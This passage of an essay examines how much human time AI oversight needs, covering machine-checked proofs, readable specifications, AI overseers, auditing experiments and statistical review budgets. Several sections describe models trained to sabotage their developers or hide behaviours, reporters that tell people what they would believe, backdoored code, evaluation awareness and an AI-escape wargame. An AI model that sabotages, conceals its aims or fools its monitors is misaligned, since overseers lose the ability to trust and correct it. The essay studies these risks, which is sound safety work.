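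This is a strong argument that the question can be studied before a dangerous model exists, and it applies to time as well. Researchers could plant the same fault in each new generation of models and record how long people take to explain it. If the time rose from three hours to six and then to twelve, they would know it was doubling and could work out when it would exceed the hours they had. The test would be less informative about a sudden change, such as a model that stopped writing down its reasoning. It would also help only if developers waited for the result before training the next model.

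## Does a machine-checked proof remove the need for human understanding?

A *formal proof* spells out a mathematical argument in steps small enough for a program to check, so computers can already verify proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. If developers could prove in this way that an AI system was safe, perhaps nobody would need to spend years studying its neurons.

The most famous example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written themselves (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Reading it at 400 lines per working day would take 170 years.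 The fastest checker took three minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof, applies a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any proof with a step that breaks one. One rule allows the step from "A" and "A implies B" to "B", whatever A and B are about. A proof can also rely on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

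It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study accepted wrong programs that passed a few simple tests, but a formal proof has to be right at every step. The kernel also checks the last line as strictly as the first, whereas a lawyer reading a long contract is less careful by page 3,000.

People still have to make sure that the kernel works, and that the statement it checked is the one they care about. If the statement is about the physical world, they also have to make sure that its assumptions about the world are true.

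### When the checker has bugs

For years, people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how that changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem it had been given. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

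The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner went further and supervised Claude as it wrote a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that con-leche can't accept a false theorem as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause errors, as de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler.

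This is somewhat circular, because Claude wrote con-leche and its proof, Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and con-leche then checked a Riemann proof that Claude had helped to find. But several other checkers also accepted the Riemann proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages. For the proof to be wrong, all of them would have to miss the error, so it deserves more confidence than most human referees' reports. Anyone can also reuse Breitner's work by running con-leche on any Lean proof, whereas a person who has read one proof still has to read the next.

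### Verified but not understood

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician whom McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*, says of the Riemann proof, "We don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 21 working years to read it.

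In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries match. They used a computer to check far more cases than anyone could by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting their proof changed the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians had always been able to *survey* a proof, meaning read it through and see that it worked, but nobody could survey the computer's part. He thought relying on the computer was rather like the practice of some imaginary Martians, who accept whatever a genius called Simon says he has proved.

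Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is only how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, mathematicians had found another way of checking. Teller seems to be right. Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* records that Georges Gonthier formally verified the four-colour theorem in 2004, using the proof assistant Coq, and that mathematicians hardly reacted to this and similar milestones.

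Whether someone can survey a proof also depends on how much time she has. Given 170 years, she could survey Alpöge's proof line by line, but she might still not understand why the theorem is true.

Also in 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs would never make programs trustworthy. They said that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are too long and dull. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed their essay as a political pamphlet.

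De Millo and his co-authors underestimated how well a checker could replace readers, but they were right that trusting a proof is a social process. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof within about a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and others had run different checkers or confirmed that it proved the right theorem, all of which they could do without reading the proof.

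Two weeks later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing *exotic spheres*, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformations but not under smooth ones. The six papers run to about 465 pages, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*. They give two arguments. One uses methods that Kim Morrison helped to invent, and the Lean proof covers only the other. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was excited by both but joked that the argument without a Lean proof might be nonsense. Morrison could therefore rely on the result before knowing whether the argument based on Morrison's own ideas was correct.

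Verification and human understanding sometimes go together. Human experts have worked through an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). When Claude found new results about the Riemann zeta function in August, Anthropic had two mathematicians study them while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

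De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share, partly because a person can, in principle, check such a proof alone, without trusting anyone. This is hard in practice with any long proof. Formal proofs make it easier in some ways, since one person can run a checker, but she may need a very large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic, whose proof he was checking, lent him time on a machine with 96 cores.

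De Toffoli and Duede's better reason is that the ideas in a proof help mathematicians extend their subject. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have a similar concern. Their *Explaining the New Policies* says AI lets people write papers solving important open problems without understanding the problems. Such authors may be unable to answer basic questions about their own work or say what to study next.

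The 2027 conference therefore requires a 20-to-30-minute video for each paper, in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allows reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The conference's public list has 1,665 submissions, so watching a 25-minute video for each would take 694 hours, or seven hours per person if the 99 committee members divided them up. The rules don't require anyone to watch them. This test of understanding is easy to run but probably not strict, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and a reviewer can't ask questions during a video.

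### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Someone who only wants to rely on the Riemann hypothesis can ignore the 17 million lines, but she still has to know what they prove. The statement, which takes two lines of Lean, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Even this takes some knowledge to read. For example, the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one there and the statement excludes the case where s is 1.

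Small mistakes in a statement are easy to miss. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake. Making a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the *specification* for a sorting program, the formal statement of what it must do, requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a checker will accept a proof that it does.

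The reader also has to understand the definitions behind the statement. The Riemann hypothesis needs only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts have checked. Xena describes two statements that need many more definitions. The first column of figures below shows how much someone would have to read, and the second shows how many 400-line sittings that would take.

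| What someone would read | Lines | Sittings |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis: the statement, relying on Mathlib | 2 | less than 1 |
| Classification of finite simple groups: the definitions | about 5,600 | 14 |
| Hodge conjecture: the statement and its definitions | over 10,000 | over 25 |
| Riemann hypothesis: the proof | 17 million | 42,500 |

In November, Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions used to state the classification of finite simple groups. He thought the best evidence for the definitions was an AI system's proof of the statement. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but it doesn't show that the statement is strong enough.

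Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who assumed that the code always proved the main theorem would have been wrong in about one case in eight.

### What it costs to prove a program correct

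People used to spend much more time on proofs about programs than on the programs' specifications. The classic example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that the code meets a formal specification. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites their finding that proving took about ten times as long as designing and writing the code. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C.

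Langley points out that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. Language models are therefore well suited to writing proofs, because nobody has to like or understand the result. Breitner explained his idea for a self-justifying checker to Claude on 30 July 2026. He abandoned that first attempt, but by 15 October Lean shipped with con-leche, a checker with a complete proof. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI agents formalised most of the proof of the original Poincaré conjecture in half a month, mainly following a book of more than 500 pages.

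Companies are also proving properties of software they already use. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, lists Microsoft's verification of cryptographic code among its milestones for July 2026. Cryptography suits this approach because an exact standard usually defines what an algorithm should compute.

If an engineer spends two weeks on a specification and ten years on the proof, the specification takes less than half a percent of her time. If AI can write the proof overnight, the specification takes almost all of her time, and reading it less carefully to finish sooner puts the result at risk.

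### Can people read specifications?

Engineers often describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that made such claims about temporal logic, which describes what must happen and when. None had tested the claim on people other than their own authors.

Siu and colleagues then tested it on 62 people, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, a blue agent had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into a red agent. Each person saw 30 starting positions with a specification for the blue team's plans, and had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

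Someone could easily get this wrong. Suppose a specification says that the agent must avoid the red team, be at the flag at some time in the first 20 steps, and be at home at some time in the first 20 steps. An agent that starts at home and walks to the flag satisfies the specification without bringing the flag back, even though the specification sounds reasonable.

The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid. The participants leaned towards answering "valid", and they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

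The specifications were only 17 to 49 symbols long. Within this range, longer ones weren't significantly harder, and writing them out in English or drawing them as decision trees didn't significantly help. A person could read any of these formulas in a minute or two, so the difficulty was in working out what they allowed.

Most of the participants had little background in formal methods, and specialists would probably do better. Participants who were more familiar with the subject tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak and only 13 people rated themselves as familiar. Siu and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which students on a verification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but were right about incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

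The problem remains when AI writes the specification. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) notes that engineers now use language models to turn requirements into formulas, but that people must supervise this accurately because the models make mistakes. This supervision is the same task that Siu and colleagues' participants found so hard.

A computer could help by showing her examples of what a specification allows. If she saw the agent standing at the flag when time ran out, she would recognize the mistake without reading the formula. But this works only if the computer happens to show her a bad example, and a real system can behave in far more ways than an agent on a small grid.

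### From programs to the physical world

Some researchers want proofs that cover what an AI system does in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety guarantee with three parts: a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide such guarantees.

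*Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of this approach, describes a small success in which an automated tool worked out the algorithm a neural network had learned for adding numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The talk also argues that general AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, much as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

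Addition needs no world model, and anyone can read the specification. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the physical world is different, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove much. The philosopher James Fetzer made a related objection to program verification in 1988, pointing out that a proof is about an abstract program, while the program runs on a physical machine that can fail in ways the proof doesn't cover.

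Steve Omohundro, who supports provable safety, replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and agreed with most of Dickson's specific points. But he thinks engineers' past neglect of formal methods is a poor guide to the future, because they will face much more powerful adversaries and AI will become much better at mathematics. AI has since become much better at mathematics, as he predicted, which helps with the verifier but doesn't supply the missing rules of biology. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that one kind of proposal would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other safety work.

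Defenders of provable safety sometimes appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a system is safe, there is a proof that it is. But a system may be safe because of facts that the axioms leave out, and then there may be no proof. Even when a proof exists in principle, the theorem doesn't limit its length or the time needed to find it.

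A proof's guarantee can be much weaker than the bound it proves, because the world model it relies on may be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. If we can't say what would happen in that case, we can only conclude that the chance of disaster is at most about 1%. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would roughly halve this figure, while proving a tighter bound would hardly change it.

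Understanding the proof also matters more in a safety argument than in pure mathematics, where nobody will discover that an axiom was slightly off. Suppose a proof that a chemical plant is safe assumes that a valve closes within two seconds, and engineers later find that it sometimes takes three. Someone who understood the proof might know at once whether the extra second mattered. If nobody understood it, the engineers could change the assumption and ask an AI to prove the result again, which might take only a night. Being able to redo the proof is a good reason not to worry too much about unreadable proofs, but it helps only with assumptions that someone has thought to question.

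### Could anyone read a specification of "causes no harm"?

A person can read some useful specifications in an hour. Specifying that a program never opens a network connection might take a page or two of definitions. A bank could specify that no payment above a certain amount goes through without two signatures. At 400 lines an hour, a careful person could read either specification and still have time to try examples.

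"The system causes no harm" is shorter than both. The usual statement of the Hodge conjecture is too, but it takes more than 10,000 lines with its definitions included. Mathematicians agree on what the Hodge conjecture means, whereas people disagree about what counts as harm. A surgeon cuts her patients, a careful lender turns people away, and a cheaper product can put a rival's employees out of work. A formal definition of harm would have to settle every such case that the system might meet.

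A definition of harm would also have to specify what outcomes are compared with. If harm means leaving someone worse off than they would have been without the system, the world model has to predict what would have happened without it. A medical system that never recommends treatment would then count as harmless. If failing to help also counts as harm, the same system might harm thousands of people a day. A reader could spend an hour on either definition without noticing what it implied.

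Developers can still prove narrower claims. If they wrote a hundred specifications that each took an hour to read, one person could read them all in two and a half weeks, which is a reasonable amount of time for an important system. But she would learn only which harms the developers had ruled out, and would still have to think of the ones they had missed.

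## What changes when other AI systems do the understanding?

When people don't have time to read every line or think of every harm, the most common suggestion is to ask another AI system to do it. AI systems don't lose concentration after thousands of pages, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people judge the decisions and contracts that code has to respect, while machines check each change to the code against them. These decisions and contracts are short, stable and far fewer than the changes.

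People also need time to decide whether to trust the *overseer*, the system that does the checking. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its overseer misses fewer than one bad code change in a thousand. It has to show the overseer about 3,000 known bad changes, and the overseer has to catch them all. If a person needs ten minutes to confirm that each change is bad, the test takes 500 hours of human work.

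That saves people a lot of time if the overseer then checks a million changes, which would take them 83 working years at the same rate. But the result applies only to bad changes like those in the test. The company also has to repeat the test whenever it replaces the overseer or the system that writes the code.

### Models that imitate a judge

The AI overseer that needs the least computing power is a *reward model*, which predicts how a person would rate a piece of work. It is fast, but it reproduces the mistakes people make when their time is limited. A reward model that perfectly imitated the ten-minute judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment would accept every wrong program they accepted. More computing power would only help a reward model predict the judges' ten-minute verdicts more accurately.

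Someone has to judge a sample more slowly to reveal the problem, because comparing the reward model with the same judges would only show that their verdicts match. If a careful verdict takes two hours, 500 verdicts would take one person half a working year.

An AI judge that makes its own assessment doesn't have this limit, but a model can learn the judge's weaknesses, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

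Other AI critics object while a system is working. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses weaker overseers to hold a stronger agent's rate of violations to a chosen target, but the method requires feedback after each action on whether that action did harm. If nobody notices a fault for a year, the method counts the action as harmless and becomes less strict.

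### Two hours to audit five models

Anthropic audits its models before release with an automated auditor and a human one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of this audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by tossing a coin for each model.

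Reading every transcript would have left him less than four seconds for each, so he concentrated on those the automated auditor had scored as most concerning. Its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although it had flagged individual transcripts correctly almost every time, including some in which a model stated that it meant to sabotage Anthropic. That evidence was lost when the automated auditor summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour.

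Two hours were enough partly because the sabotage was undisguised. A person can recognise the problem in seconds when the model's goal of sabotage is written in the transcript. If the sabotage had looked like ordinary bugs, Bowman might have needed an hour for each suspicious transcript, which would have limited him to two.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that were harder to catch. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was trained not to confess it. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used another model to write many passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

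A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the answers, but a real developer would have ten suspicions about each model and wouldn't know which, if any, was right. If each suspicion takes three hours to confirm or dismiss, checking them could take up to 30 hours per model, and in 42% of runs none of the ten would match the hidden behaviour. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one would probably do better.

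Running an investigator more often also creates work for people. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent solved an earlier auditing game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Ten independent runs would have a 75% chance of at least one success, but someone would have to work out which of the ten reports to believe.

### Letting AI look inside

AI systems can also do the slow work of interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI investigator five tools for examining or changing a model's internal activity. The tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the model's activity towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Even when a tool produced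 good evidence, the investigator sometimes couldn't separate it from noise or draw the right conclusion.

A person who relies on automated labels for a network's neurons still has to check some of them. Checking 300 labels at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. If 15 are wrong, about 5% of all the labels probably are. In a network with a million neurons, that would be about 50,000 wrong labels, nearly all of them unidentified. Ten minutes may also be too short to spot a wrong label, as Cammarata's Titanic neuron showed.

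### What a model knows and what a person would believe

An overseer may find a problem and still not report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how ordinary training could cause this. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, then picks one after which the diamond seems safe. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

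To predict that the camera will show a picture, the system must in some sense know about the theft. Its developers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there, so they add a *reporter*, a component that answers questions using the system's internal activity. They train it on simple plans, for which people know the right answers. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of those questions right:

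- A *direct translator* takes what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

When the thief leaves a picture of the diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training doesn't favour the translator, because both give the same answers on every simple plan. If people get some of the training answers wrong, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

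Giving people longer to label each plan would help only up to a point. A reporter that simulates someone who studied a plan for a month will still be wrong about a theft that takes two months to uncover.

Many people have proposed ways to avoid the human simulator. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is for developers to reject reporters whose internal activity helps to predict what people will believe, because a human simulator must contain something like a model of a person.

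### Can AI teach people fast enough?

Another proposal is to use AI to improve people's understanding. AI assistants could run experiments, explain the results and suggest new theories, until people understood plans that used to fool them. People could then label those plans correctly, and a reporter that simulated an uninformed person would give wrong answers about them in training.

Christiano and colleagues object that training may produce knowledge more cheaply than science does. *Gradient descent*, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whatever way reduces its errors, whether or not anyone could understand the change, whereas scientists have to understand the changes they make. For example, a system that can explain why a protein folds into its shape might cost far more to train than one that only predicts the shape. A developer who could spend only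 slightly more than the original system cost would run out of money before people understood everything that system had learned. The system could then choose a plan that relied on something they had not yet understood, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors that let it corrupt the camera's memory.

People might learn faster if they could examine the system's concepts directly instead of rediscovering them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that matching those concepts to familiar things like diamonds might take "a mere few years". They want to establish that a team could do this with enough time, though they don't expect anyone to have that time. The procedure would then define which reporter is correct, and developers might be able to train a reporter to fit that definition. This is a legitimate use of an in-principle claim, since the procedure can provide a useful definition even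 if nobody carries it out. But developers would still need a way to train the right reporter without carrying out the procedure, and Christiano and colleagues hadn't found one.

### Explanations that no person reads

The Alignment Research Center's current research does not require people to learn the new concepts. *Competing with sampling* sets out a plan in which an explanation of a network may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic.

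Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is 10^-18, so someone testing the model at random would need about 10^18 tests to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, using about three million tests in total. A person can follow this explanation, but ARC expects most of the structure in real networks to be far too complex for a person to follow.

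The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such explanations *heuristic arguments*, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares them with proofs. A proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, so for a large network its guarantee is too weak to be useful. A heuristic argument assumes that the parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason like this when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it.

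A computer can also score these explanations without a person reading them. ARC's example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits of surprise, one for each output that could have been false. If we notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, the total falls to about 107 bits, including one bit for the explanation. If we notice that half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them must be true, the total is 23 bits, all for the explanation. A search program could look for the explanation with the lowest total.

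The method doesn't provide certainty, because an undiscovered connection could overturn the estimate. It also doesn't require people to understand the estimate, so if the algorithm puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, perhaps nobody will be able to explain why. People would still have to check the algorithm, but they could reuse it on many models, as with a proof checker. They would also have to define a catastrophe. ARC suggests using a detector made of AI systems that investigate each output, but acknowledges that a smarter model might fool it. The estimate would then measure how often the detector goes off, which could be much less often than catastrophes happen.

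So far, the method works on networks that haven't been trained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple networks with random parameters without running any inputs through them. They calculated statistics of each layer's activity, such as its mean and variance, from those of the layer before. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat testing on random inputs for the same computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which is encouraging because catastrophes should be rare.

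Trained networks are harder because they contain structure that the algorithm must be given. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and giving it to the algorithm. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher doubts that an explanation of limited size could cover scheming well enough without also having to explain countless irrelevant details. A 2026 reply from ARC describes a bolder plan to build up, during training, a single explanation about as large as the network. For a network with a trillion parameters, both the network and its explanation would be too large for a person to read.

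### When the overseer is weaker

For now, developers have to rely on overseers they built by ordinary training, and these may be weaker than the systems they oversee. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. They had models of different general ability play four games against each other as overseer or opponent, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

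| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The debate figure is hardly better than it looks beside the others, since a judge who guesses gets 50%.

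These estimates already assume the best use of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which in turn checks an even stronger one. This saves a lot of human time, because people have to check only the first and weakest overseer. But every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 59% of the time. Adding steps is worthwhile only if the smaller capability gaps between models make each step much more reliable. In games that favoured the opponent, Engels and colleagues found that a single step was best.

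The percentages are a poor guide to current systems because the models are old, they were instructed to misbehave, and many of the backdoors were obvious to people. The differences between the games are more useful. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, rather than because they hid them better. Developers may be able to choose forms of oversight in which, as in debate, greater ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

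### Errors that overseers share

Engels and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the steps as if they were independent, but warned that errors at one step could make errors at another more or less likely. The same issue arises when several overseers check the same work. If three overseers each miss 10% of bad actions independently, one bad action in a thousand gets past all three. If half of each overseer's misses come from a blind spot all three share, about one in twenty gets past, which is 50 times as many, and adding a fourth overseer with the same blind spot would barely help.

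Overseers probably share more blind spots if they are copies of one model or learned from the same hurried judges. Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence that different methods have different blind spots. They gave their investigator transcripts from Petri, the kind of automated auditor that Anthropic used in its sabotage test. The investigator's overall success rate fell slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. But it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the transcripts. Its score on models with a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Using both methods would probably catch more than either alone. To find out how much more, a developer would have to test them together on cases with known answers, since their separate error rates don't show how often both fail.

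Christiano worries that people and all their AI overseers could miss the same problems. In *Returning to ARC*, he expects methods for preventing malicious behaviour to fail when people who rely on untrusted AI advice can't recognise such behaviour even after an AI points it out. He thinks many would fail at around the same time, and estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing safety methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman. If one overseer then reported an attack and another called it a false alarm, a person couldn't tell which was right.

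### Thermometers and accountants

People already trust many things they don't understand. A nurse can rely on a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works, because somebody checked it against a more accurate thermometer, which had itself been checked against a standard. A company director can sign accounts that cover a million payments because accountants examined a sample. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for AI agents in companies. Each team would supervise its own agents within limits set by the company. The company would measure how much oversight it could provide and refuse to deploy agents that needed more.

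These examples show that it can be reasonable to trust an overseer without understanding it. But a thermometer gives the same reading whether or not anyone is testing it, while Christiano says AI systems are already fully aware when developers are evaluating them. Engineers can also compare a thermometer with a standard at the temperatures where nurses will use it. But people can check a reporter's answers only about plans they understand, and they need the reporter for plans they don't understand.

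Accountants are a closer comparison, because they deal with people who hide things and may be cleverer than they are. But an embezzler often needs accomplices, who might talk, and an outside accountant has a reputation to protect. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same choice, and if they also do the auditing, nobody independent is left to object. Accounting firms also build their track records over decades, long enough for old frauds to come to light. A developer that replaces its AI overseer every six months has at most six months of experience with each one, and may not discover what an overseer missed until after replacing it.

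## How should a time budget be written into a safety claim?

Even when AI systems do most of the checking, people still spend time confirming test cases, reading flagged transcripts and deciding which overseer to believe. Anyone whose safety claim relies on that time can state it in two lines:

- For every item x in a stated set, a judge H with tools A and t minutes reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε.
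- N × r × t ≤ C, where N is the number of items that arrive in a day, r is the share that people review, and C is the total human time available in a day.

A claim can satisfy the top line but fail the one below it, because a judge could be able to do the work even though there are far too few judges. An in-principle claim uses the same formula without fixing t, so it requires only that, for each item, some value of t makes the top line true. Without a value for t, nobody can work out whether C is enough.

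An error bound that holds "for every item" is stricter than one that holds on average. A judge who is always right about the easy half of the items and wrong 60% of the time about the hard half has an average error rate of 30%. A system trained to get past her would learn to produce only hard items, and her error rate would then be 60%. Experiments usually measure averages, so anyone who takes ε from an experiment should say that it is an average.

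A complete claim also needs some details that the formula leaves out. Each entry below prevents a particular mistake:

- *Who judges.* A specialist may catch a flaw that the manager who signs the contract would miss. If the claim mentions only "people", a planner can assume the specialist's accuracy and the manager's availability.
- *How long she has for each item.* Otherwise the evidence may come from people who had ten hours, while the plan allows ten minutes.
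- *What help she has.* A reviewer who can run a program will catch faults that she would miss by reading it.
- *How often she accepts bad items, and how often she rejects good ones.* A single accuracy figure can hide a judge who simply agrees with a system that is usually right.
- *Whether anything has optimised the items to persuade this judge.* Wen and colleagues' judges made more mistakes after the model's training, although their time limit stayed the same.
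- *How many items arrive.* In the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every minute a reviewer spends on one output delays everything behind it, so reviewers check fewer outputs as the queue grows. A review time that researchers measured without a queue may not last.
- *When the verdict is due.* A correct verdict that arrives after the release can't prevent it.

### Ten thousand outputs a day

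A company's AI system might answer 10,000 insurance claims a day. If a trained reviewer takes 20 minutes to check one answer, checking them all would take 417 people working eight hours each. If the company has five reviewers, they can check 120 answers a day, or 1.2%.

After ten days the reviewers have checked 1,200 randomly chosen answers and found no faults. If a share q of all answers were faulty, the chance of drawing 1,200 sound ones would be (1 − q)^1200, which is 5% when q is about 0.25%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.25% of the answers are faulty, provided its reviewers never miss a fault. If they catch only 60% of faults, the limit rises to 0.25% ÷ 0.6, or about 0.42%, which would allow about 42 faulty answers a day.

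In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses the same statistics to work out when someone can safely stop checking an AI system's drafts. Showing that the fault rate is below q takes about 3/q checks that find no faults. For a limit of one in a million, that is about three million checks. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 500 working years, even if the reviewers never missed a fault.

So the bound is little help against faults that are rare by design. Suppose the system produces one disastrous answer every ten days. Its fault rate is 0.001%, far below the limit, and the reviewers have a 1.2% chance of drawing that answer and a 0.7% chance of catching it. The bound still holds, but it doesn't protect anyone if one such answer can do the damage.

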